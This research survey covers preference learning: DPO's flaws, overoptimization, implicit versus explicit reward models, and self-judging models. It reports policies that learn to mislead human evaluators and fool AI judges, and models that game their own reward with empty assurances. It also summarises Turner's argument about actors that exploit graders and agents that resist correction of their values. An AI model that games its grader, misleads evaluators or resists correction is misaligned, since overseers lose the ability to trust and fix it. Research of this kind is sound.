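Another difficulty is that language models can't set the probability of every answer independently, because all answers share the same parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this can make DPO backfire. Their example adapts easily to the chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Suppose the chatbot has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probabilities of a plain harmful answer, an emoji answer and a refusal are proportional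 to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so all three are equally likely. People compare only refusals and plain harmful answers, and they prefer the refusal 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for true rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta$ at 1, DPO fits these choices exactly by moving $\theta$ to -1:

| Answer | In the comparisons? | Before DPO | After DPO |
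|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | 33% | 24% |
| Plain harmful answer | Yes | 33% | 9% |
| Emoji answer | No | 33% | 67% |

DPO has doubled the probability of an answer that was in none of the comparisons, and the average true reward has fallen from 0.33 to 0.24. Two-stage training with a correct reward model would leave $\theta$ at 0, because moving it in either direction makes refusals rarer. But the reward model would have to score emoji answers correctly without having been trained on any.

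In the original example, people compare every pair of answers, but one pair makes up most of the data. DPO then lowers both the probability of the best answer and the average true reward, even with unlimited data, exact training and a starting policy that writes all the answers equally often. If a different pair makes up most of the data, DPO improves the same policy, so the result depends on how often people compare each pair.

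Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a correction that gives each answer in the training data an adjustable offset. The offsets can account for people's choices when the policy's parameters cannot. A penalty restricts them to reward differences that would not change the policy in two-stage training. On a test of academic knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25% before training. After training on general preference data, it scored 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the test's own subject matter, it scored 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. To fix the chatbot, AuxDPO would still need comparisons that include emoji answers, because without them the offsets and the move to $\theta = -1$ fit the data equally well.

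Inexact training can also cause problems, because individual training steps sometimes lower the probability of both answers in a comparison. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the other from 10% to 1%, the ratio between them improves from 1 to 5, but 14 percentage points of probability move to answers outside the comparison.

Both routes also assume that one score per answer can explain people's choices. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that they prefer A to C about 84% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, no scores fit, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch by adding up the log odds around each triangle of answers. The sums are all zero only when scores can fit the preferences.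 They prove that a larger network cannot remove the part of DPO's error that comes from this mismatch. A separate Bradley-Terry reward model has the same limitation.

### Overoptimization without a separate model to exploit

To test whether direct methods overoptimize, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. They tried DPO and two related methods: IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards, and SLiC, whose loss stops falling once the gap is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones at four points during training and at the end.

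With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the KL penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$.

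The 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest were less prone to it, and with IPO they showed little or none. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences", which introduced IPO, had argued that DPO does not enforce its KL penalty effectively. If everyone prefers the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy raises that answer's probability relative to the other's, however large the ratio already is.

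The accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC, and for IPO the two were correlated only because larger models did better on both. Correcting for DPO's tendency to produce long answers did not prevent overoptimization. All the win rates were based on GPT-4's judgments rather than those of humans, so the curves don't reflect any faults that GPT-4 failed to detect.

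In a two-stage pipeline, a wrongly scored answer does harm only if the policy finds it. In DPO, fitting the scores and changing the policy are the same step, so an arbitrary score for an unseen answer changes how often the policy writes it. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained on one comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods they tested moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made the two sequences in it less likely. Dropping the reward model also doesn't avoid the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for a given number of comparisons, because that limit covers policies that learn from the comparisons directly.

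### Why a separate judge can help

A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, yet Swamy and colleagues found that adding one produced better policies. They again used summarization and Pythia models, and they trained every policy with DPO so that a difference in optimizers could not explain the result. They trained one version on the human comparisons and the other on comparisons made by a separate reward model, which they had trained on the same human data from the same starting model. For each prompt, the policy generated 25 summaries, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair.

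The version with the reward model clearly won in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. It even improved a policy that had already finished ordinary DPO, with no new human data. Its win-rate advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out explanations for the gap. Both versions used the same form of KL penalty, so a difference in penalties could not explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts labeled by the reward model barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the search easier. The advantage also persisted when all the training comparisons came from a single policy.

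They favor the explanation that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn to judge summaries from less data than a policy would need to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple reward. DPO's implicit reward does not offer this advantage, because it is a sum of the policy's log probabilities for each word, and choosing each word well requires knowing how good the rest of the answer can be.

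If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging an output is no simpler than producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When summaries were two words long, the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other case, the true reward was word overlap with a particular reference summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this case. These results support the explanation but come from one kind of task and fairly small models.

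### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one uses the probability the language model assigns to the answer.

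One task was to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit reward models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, yet they produced no correct routes. This is possible because an implicit reward can provably score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, that factor is about 7, so a policy that succeeds once in a billion attempts could learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while still succeeding only about seven times in a billion.

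Razin and colleagues say implicit rewards are weak because they depend on exact wording. Making some words more likely makes others less likely, including words that mean the same thing. In one experiment, they trained reward models to score answers that agreed with a statement above answers that disagreed, and then paraphrased the answers. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly.

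The pattern was more mixed in larger tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat comparisons | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same source | 97% | 97% |
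| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Implicit rewards were usually less accurate than explicit reward models when the wording changed, but as accurate or more so when the subject changed. Swamy and colleagues had taken the lower accuracy of implicit rewards as evidence that producing good responses is harder to learn than judging them. The Hamiltonian cycle result weakens that evidence. But Razin and colleagues accept that this difference in difficulty may still explain why DPO produces worse policies, since a model can judge well without being able to write well.

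### Which route does better?

Theoretical results don't show that either DPO or training a separate reward model is better in every case. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, find that the better choice depends on whether the reward model or the policy cannot represent what it needs to learn. Even when both can, the two methods can need different amounts of data. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey.

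*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a result that favors separate reward models. If the Bradley-Terry assumptions are wrong by an amount $\gamma$, DPO loses true reward at least in proportion to $\gamma$, while the two-stage pipeline's loss is at most proportional to $\gamma^2$. When $\gamma$ is 0.08, its square is about 0.006. The result requires a reward model with enough capacity, but Wills and colleagues showed that capacity does not help with preferences that no set of scores can fit. The paper does not conclude that the two-stage pipeline is always better.

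### What DPO restores

DPO fully restores none of the five safety properties. It does not prevent inflated expectations, because a policy trained with DPO always scores higher than the starting policy on its own implicit reward. The average implicit reward rises by $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which can't be negative. In the one-parameter chatbot example, it rises by 0.58 while the true reward falls by 0.09. Small errors can also still cause large regret, since the policy in that example fits every comparison perfectly and its true reward still falls.

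DPO also gives the policy no incentive to ask people what they want, because training produces a single policy without estimating the uncertainty in its implicit reward. DPO keeps the policy from steering the feedback only if people make all the comparisons before training, as with a frozen reward model.

DPO comes closest to restoring the reward's access to what the policy has learned, because the policy and its implicit reward are the same network. But the preference comparisons still come from people, who may lack some of that knowledge. If they prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, DPO makes the wrong answer more likely.

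## What happens when one model both acts and judges?

A model that judges its own answers can use everything it learned as an actor, but it does not reliably do so. In experiments with school mathematics, a model trained on its own verdicts came to accept about 90% of its wrong answers. Making the judge solve each problem first cut false acceptances to about 1%, but this works only if the judge can solve the problem. Training on self-assigned rewards often improves a model for a while and then collapses, but a small share of true answers can prevent the collapse.

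### What the judge needs to know

The fifth safety property is that the judge has the information the actor has. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from video clips, called the difficulty of building such a judge the *informed oversight* problem. Suppose people ask an AI system for an original painting and it copies an obscure one. A judge who sees only the painting would have to search every existing work to detect the copying. If a copy and an original look equally good, the judge has to give them the same score. A suspicious judge can lower both scores, but training still doesn't favor the original.

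A judge that sees everything the actor does may still fail to predict the effects. For example, an agent that defends a computer network might send a string of bits that looks harmless but lets an attacker in.

A judge could reject every action it does not understand. But some actions work well for reasons that are hard to discover, and a policy trained under this rule would never take them. The rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

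The LessWrong article *informed oversight* describes another attempted solution, in which the judge sees the actor's thought processes as well as its action. The judge could then use all the actor's information, but it would need to understand something about how the actor thinks. A model that judges itself might seem to meet this condition automatically, since the same network acts and judges.

Human evaluators often know less than the model they are judging. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which language models learned through RLHF to mislead the people evaluating them. Later work, including Zhou's, tests whether AI judges are harder to mislead.

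### Measuring disagreement between policy and reward model

When the policy and the reward model are separate, developers can look for answers on which they disagree. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, measure this by sampling several answers to a prompt and comparing each answer's score with its probability under the starting policy:

$$\text{conflict}(x,y) = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

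Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the sample, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are those of the log probabilities. In the earlier chatbot example, the emoji answer gets the highest score but makes up only 0.1% of the starting policy's answers. If a sample contained one refusal, one plain harmful answer and one emoji answer, their conflict scores would be about 0.8, 1.9 and 2.6, so the emoji answer would stand out.

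A second measure, *Kendall's tau*, covers the whole sample. It is the number of pairs of answers that the policy and the reward model rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from -1 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). For the three chatbot answers, one pair is in the same order and two are in opposite orders, so tau is -1/3.

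Liu, Khajavi and colleagues used both measures to choose which answers should get extra labels. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o supplied the labels in place of people. In a test of helpfulness, a policy trained on the original reward model averaged a gold reward of -2.32. Extra labels on randomly chosen answers raised this to 1.03, and the same number on high-conflict answers raised it to 3.36. Stricter conflict thresholds gave better results with fewer labels, but random samples of matching size also did better as they shrank, so conflict cannot fully explain the gains.

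These measures can also miss important errors. The experiments sampled eight answers per prompt, which would include the emoji answer less than 1% of the time. There is also no conflict to detect if the policy and the reward model make the same mistake, which is a particular concern when one model both acts and judges.

### Training a model on its own scores

*Self-rewarding* training repeats a short loop:

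1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, now with instructions for judging, scores them.
3. The training program updates the model to prefer the answers that scored higher.
4. The updated model writes and scores a new set of answers.

One weakness is that progress may stop if the model improves at writing faster than at judging. A later version therefore has the model evaluate its own judgments too, but these evaluations also come from the model.

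Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, bring in outside information. URPO stands for Unified Reward & Policy Optimization, and it trains one model with GRPO on three kinds of data:

- *Ranked answers.* The model scores several existing answers to a question. Its reward is the Kendall's tau between its ranking and one from people or another AI model.
- *Mathematics and coding problems.* The model writes solutions, and a program checks them.
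- *Open-ended instructions.* The model writes eight answers and then scores all eight in a single reply. Those scores become the answers' rewards.

If the model ranks four answers correctly except for swapping two neighbors, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so its reward is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on ranked answers and checkable problems, so it practices judging before its own scores count.

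Lu and colleagues compared URPO with training against separate, frozen reward models. They used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge how well it followed instructions on a test called AlpacaEval:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| Separate reward model that outputs a number | 36.40 | 32.08 |
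| Separate reward model that writes out scores | 42.24 | 32.66 |
| URPO | 44.84 | 35.66 |

URPO also beat the separate judge on AlpacaEval with two other base models, although mathematics results were about equal on one of them. An ordinary Llama model became unstable and collapsed under reinforcement learning, so the researchers switched to a version with extra training in reasoning.

The single model also judged slightly better than the separate one, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The separate judge had trained only on ranked answers, so the improvement came from adding checkable problems in mathematics and code. But this single model had trained only on those two kinds of data, never on its own scores, and it reached just 31.43 on AlpacaEval.

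Removing the ranked answers hurt performance much more. A model trained on checkable problems and its own scores reached only 62.39 on RewardBench, compared with 57.22 for the untrained model. Lu and colleagues conclude that a self-judging model needs outside preference data because it might otherwise exploit weaknesses in its own judgments. They did not test how often URPO's judge accepts wrong answers from its own policy.

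### More convincing, but no more correct

Zhou measured this using grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and kept it from reasoning at length before answering, which held its accuracy to about 20%. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Direct Preference Optimization then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. A separate program checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the known solutions, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

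After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of all answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Before training, it accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Afterward it accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of those the judge accepted, the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so the judge's verdicts had widened the gap, not the training algorithm. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so the model had not simply learned to write longer answers. These wrong answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

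Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen3 model (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

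The table shows one training run. Averaged over three runs, the three-model panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. Results were worse when the panel's verdict was the training reward. The panel's acceptance rate for the policy's wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for the larger Qwen3 model, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou argues that these judges share mistakes because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel where an extra vote to accept never hurts an answer's chances. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, so requiring a unanimous vote cannot solve the problem.

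### When is the effect large?

Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-c)f - cm \;\le\; 1-c$$

Zhou presents the limit of $1-c$ as a claim that experiments could refute. It is really a matter of arithmetic, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. The experiments do show how close training can bring a judge to the limit:

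| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, school mathematics, little reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8 billion parameters, same task | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics with full reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | -4 points |

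When a model already answers most questions correctly, there are few wrong answers for the judge to accept. This is mainly why acceptance was only slightly inflated in the experiment with full reasoning, even though the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The same judge could do more harm on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

The effect also varies between models and between runs. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both actor and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, without a significant change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with a Llama model, because that judge initially accepted only 13% of the model's wrong answers.

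Selection alone can inflate a judge's acceptance rate, without any training. In a programming test, Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and pick one that it judged correct. With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that passed the tests by 20 percentage points. Picking from 16 widened that gap to 59 points, while the share that passed barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

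### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen3 judge could have caught most of these mistakes, because it solved 93% of the problems on its own. When told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well.

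A simple argument limits how often such a judge can be fooled. Suppose it reaches its own answer independently of the policy's, and let $s$ be how often it is right on the problems that the policy gets wrong. It can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer itself, so

$$f \le 1-s$$

With $s$ at 0.93, a judge that recomputes the answer independently can accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted 71.9%, so either it did not follow the instruction or the answer in front of it influenced its solution, which Zhou calls *anchoring*. This result shows that sharing weights does not guarantee an informed judge, since the network had the knowledge needed to reject the answer but the judge did not use it.

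Zhou also used the independent judge's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason for longer. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of text), while the independent one could reason for up to 2,048. The policy in the main experiment was also unusually weak for its size, because it could not reason at length. In practice, the policy and the judge may be equally capable and make the same mistakes. The limit of $1-s$ still applies, but it offers little protection if the judge cannot solve the problems the policy gets wrong.

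In the programming test, when a judge with 8 billion parameters had to commit to a solution first, the gap after choosing among 16 programs fell from 38 to 23 points. For the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points. The method also works only when a program can match answers exactly, so it does not yet apply to essays or advice.

### How self-judging collapses

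Some methods skip the written verdict and reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that such rewards, which come only from the model, lead to early gains followed by collapse. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, but with 512 or more the models consistently learned to exploit the reward.

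Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives one of them. If the policy answers three times and training rewards the majority answer, the average push toward that answer is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The policy's accuracy therefore drifts toward 100% on a problem it gets right 60% of the time, and toward 0% on one it gets right 40% of the time. Training makes the policy more confident without providing any information about which answers are correct.

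The problems also affect one another because they share parameters, and one of these might favor the same answer everywhere. With $N$ problems, each one receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from all of them. A larger dataset gives the shared preference more time to grow before the individual problems settle. In Ding's simulations, the policy began to collapse toward a single answer for every problem when

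$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F} \approx 2.6$$

Here $\lambda$ measures the strength of the shared preference, $F$ is the push at the start of training, and $F_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, about 0.096. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A policy that starts by giving its preferred answer to each problem 62% of the time collapses if there are more than about 500 problems. If it starts at 73%, the threshold is about 4,500. Above 79%, this model predicts no collapse, however many problems there are.

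Ding also trained a small neural network this way. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

Tasks without a single correct answer create other ways to fail. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one model writes research reports and chooses the criteria for scoring them. As a judge, it earns a reward when several reports written under the same criteria reach similar conclusions. When the researchers trained only the judging role, the model learned to choose superficial criteria that produced consistent reports, and the share of valid citations fell sharply. Agreement is a poor substitute for correctness here because several reports can repeat the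 same mistake.

Training both roles together improved the reports, with help from an outside controller, GPT-5.2, that restricted which criteria the model could choose. One Llama model's overall score rose from 27.0 to 30.1. GPT-5.2 also graded the final reports, so part of the gain may reflect what GPT-5.2 tends to score highly. Training worked with eight reports per question, brought little improvement with three, and collapsed with ten.

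### A few true answers can stabilize training

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much outside information a model needs when it judges its own answers. They asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether its answers to GSM8K problems were correct, and trained it with the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely tracking that of a model trained on the known answers.

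With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be correct, or to repeat the final answer many times. Averaging its verdicts with those of three other models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

When the researchers then put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable. When they did so for 1%, it declined only slightly.

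An invented example shows how giving the judge a few true answers can change what the policy learns. Suppose a judge without the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of 60% for an honest correct solution and 90% for a wrong one full of assurances. The rewards are about -0.51 and -0.11, so the policy learns to bluff. A judge with the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of nearly 100% for the honest solution, for a reward of about 0, and 0.1% for the bluff, for a reward of -6.9. If the judge has the true answer 10% of the time, the honest solution has the higher average reward, at -0.46 compared with -0.79 for the bluff.

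If true answers were available only 1% of the time, bluffing would still be the better strategy in this example, so the arithmetic does not fully explain the experiment. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers also anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The experiment used problems with definite answers, so it does not show how many true labels a model would need for tasks such as giving advice.

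### Giving a separate judge the policy's internal states

Developers can also give the judge some of the actor's information without merging the two. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which gives a separate reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes text. R2M resembles the proposal to show the judge the actor's thought processes, except that the reward model has to learn what the numbers mean.

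Each round of R2M has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, and the training program saves the hidden states from its last layer.
2. The reward model reads each answer. An added attention layer extracts information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own reading, giving the hidden states more weight as training goes on.
3. The policy trains on the resulting scores.
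4. The program takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. This changes only the added layer and the part that produces the final score. An extra term in the loss encourages the reward model to separate the answers in a group more clearly.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 30.2% of comparisons on a version of AlpacaEval when trained with a frozen reward model and 38.2% when trained with R2M. On a summarization task, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama model's win rate to 26.4%, so the states carried useful information. Updating the reward model on its own rankings without the hidden states gave a win rate of only 31.8%.

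The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test comparisons also improved in the Llama experiment, from 72.3% to 78.6%, although nobody had labeled any new answers. This is possible if most of its rankings are already right, because the added layer can learn which patterns in the hidden states usually accompany good answers and use them to correct the scores of other answers.

R2M has no direct way to correct a reward model's confident mistake. In the chatbot example, the emoji answer scores highest and the plain harmful answer lowest, so R2M would pair them and train the reward model to prefer the emoji answer by an even larger margin. The policy's hidden states might contain evidence that the emoji answer is harmful, but this training would teach the reward model to associate that evidence with a high score. The improvement on the fixed test set does not rule this out, because the test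 set may not include the answers that a heavily optimized policy writes. A person who labeled the emoji answer as harmful could reverse the preference, but Huang and colleagues designed R2M to work without new labels.

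## Is the split between policy and grader a design error or a safeguard?

The split is dangerous if the policy learns to pursue the grader's score instead of what people want. (A *grader* is anything that scores a policy, such as a reward model, a program or a person.) This tendency grew in one OpenAI model during reinforcement learning, though an attempt to find the same effect in an open model failed. But the split also lets developers test the grader for mistakes before a policy learns to exploit them.

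### An actor that looks for the grader's mistakes

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the case against the split in 2022. Turner considers an AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose people want the AI to make diamonds, and the grader scores each plan by the number of diamonds it expects. The argument then has four steps:

1. The actor wants the highest score it can get. It cares about diamonds only when they raise the score.
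2. Some plans would score extremely well without producing diamonds, because no human or learned grader judges every possible plan correctly.
3. A capable actor that searches enough plans will find these, and it will prefer them to honest plans because they score higher.
4. The designers have therefore built one part of the system to look for flaws in another, and they have to secure the grader against every plan the actor can devise.

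The argument depends mostly on its second step, that developers will fail to secure the grader against the actor. Turner personally estimated the chance of this at about 95% if the two are equally intelligent, and about 90% if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner thinks simpler goals don't help much, because a grader for picking flowers has the same weakness as a grader for human values.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues based their research program partly on the assumption that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the producer knows how the judge works and designs plans to mislead it. In Zhou's experiment, even a judge that could solve most of the problems came to accept most of the policy's wrong answers. The policy did not need to intend to mislead the judge, because training was enough to make it exploit the judge's weakness.

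Turner would rather build an AI that wants the diamonds themselves, and explains the difference using the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son wants her to rate his plans highly, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first, but the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. The first son starts spending time at the gym, which the second has no reason to do even if he knows about the crush.

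The second son can still overrate a bad plan, but he isn't looking for plans that fool him. He also compares fewer plans. Turner reports usually considering at most three before acting. In the earlier example where true values and errors have equal spread, the best-looking of three options is overrated by about 0.60 on average, compared with 2.72 for the best-looking of 10,000.

The argument is about agents whose main or only goal is a high score, not about every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded them without wanting a high grade for its own sake. Turner also accepts that developers might use a grader's scores to train an AI that cares about diamonds.

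### Objections and replies

One critic thought the argument worked only against simple graders that never change, don't check whether a plan looks suspicious, and must evaluate an enormous range of plans. After a discussion, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and added the narrower definition above, but still expects a clever actor to defeat a grader that improves alongside it. In the experiments on updated reward models, fresh labels corrected exploited scores, which partly supports the critic, but the policies were far weaker than the actors Turner has in mind.

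Another objection is that developers also have to train an agent's values, and they can make the same mistakes there as in a grader. For example, the mother might end up with a son who values challenges that require hard work. He would then enroll in harder and harder courses, and his grades would keep getting worse.

Turner replies that critics should hold both designs to the same standard. If developers succeed completely in each case, an agent that values diamonds makes diamonds, while an actor that wants a high score from a diamond-loving grader still looks for ways to fool the grader. This comparison shows that aiming at the score adds a problem, but not that developers would find it easier to instill the right values.

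Critics also doubted that the second design avoids the search for errors. Suppose an AI values diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in them. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and every cheaper process it considers gives it a reason to loosen that definition. A defender of Turner's view answered that this AI wants to get the definition right by its own standards, and would take care not to fool itself. But its definition may differ from its designers', and to them the new process could look just like an exploit.

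An agent with its own values is also harder to correct. Turner expects the son who values hard work to protect that value as he grows up, because changing it would lead to less hard work. An AI that did the same would resist developers who tried to fix a mistake in its values. If an AI instead aims for a high score from a grader, developers can redirect it by changing the grader. The grader can also give its highest score to a plan that first finds out what people want. This advantage is lost if a plan for fooling the grader scores higher.

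### Does a policy trained on a score aim at it?

Turner's argument applies to standard RLHF only if training on a grader's scores produces a policy that optimizes for high scores. Turner says it doesn't have to, because rewards in reinforcement learning strengthen whatever computations led to them. For example, the simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues trained to do backflips could have learned to do them without representing a reward model.

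A policy can overoptimize without aiming for a high score. In the chatbot example, the policy writes emoji answers because training made them more likely. A policy that has learned only this trick will keep using it when the grader changes. One that aims for a high score is more flexible, because it can work out what a new grader rewards and exploit flaws it never encountered in training.

Reward alone does not determine which kind of policy emerges. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting patterns of thought based on the behavior they cause and how likely they were before training. In a coding agent, the goal of writing good code and the goal of getting a high score may both lead it to pass the same tests. Training then reinforces both goals equally, and whichever was more likely at the start remains more likely.

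Selection can also spread a trait that does nothing to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If a round of training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $w$, the average level of a trait $s$ changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Suppose a policy thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of those and 60% of the others. If $w$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, one round raises the share of attempts with such thoughts to 12.9%, and ten rounds raise it to 66%. The arithmetic is the same whether those thoughts caused the successes or merely accompanied careful work. In a test on a small policy trained with GRPO, reward depended only on an action's quality, and the equation closely matched the spread of a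 trait correlated with quality.

Thinking about the grader may have a further advantage, because it can help on any task. If 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, about 100 updates reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, while all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards. With 100 kinds of task, only about 10 updates reinforce the trick. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking thoughts are at the start, the more varied the training must be for them to take over. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where they take over and where they don't is nearly a straight line.

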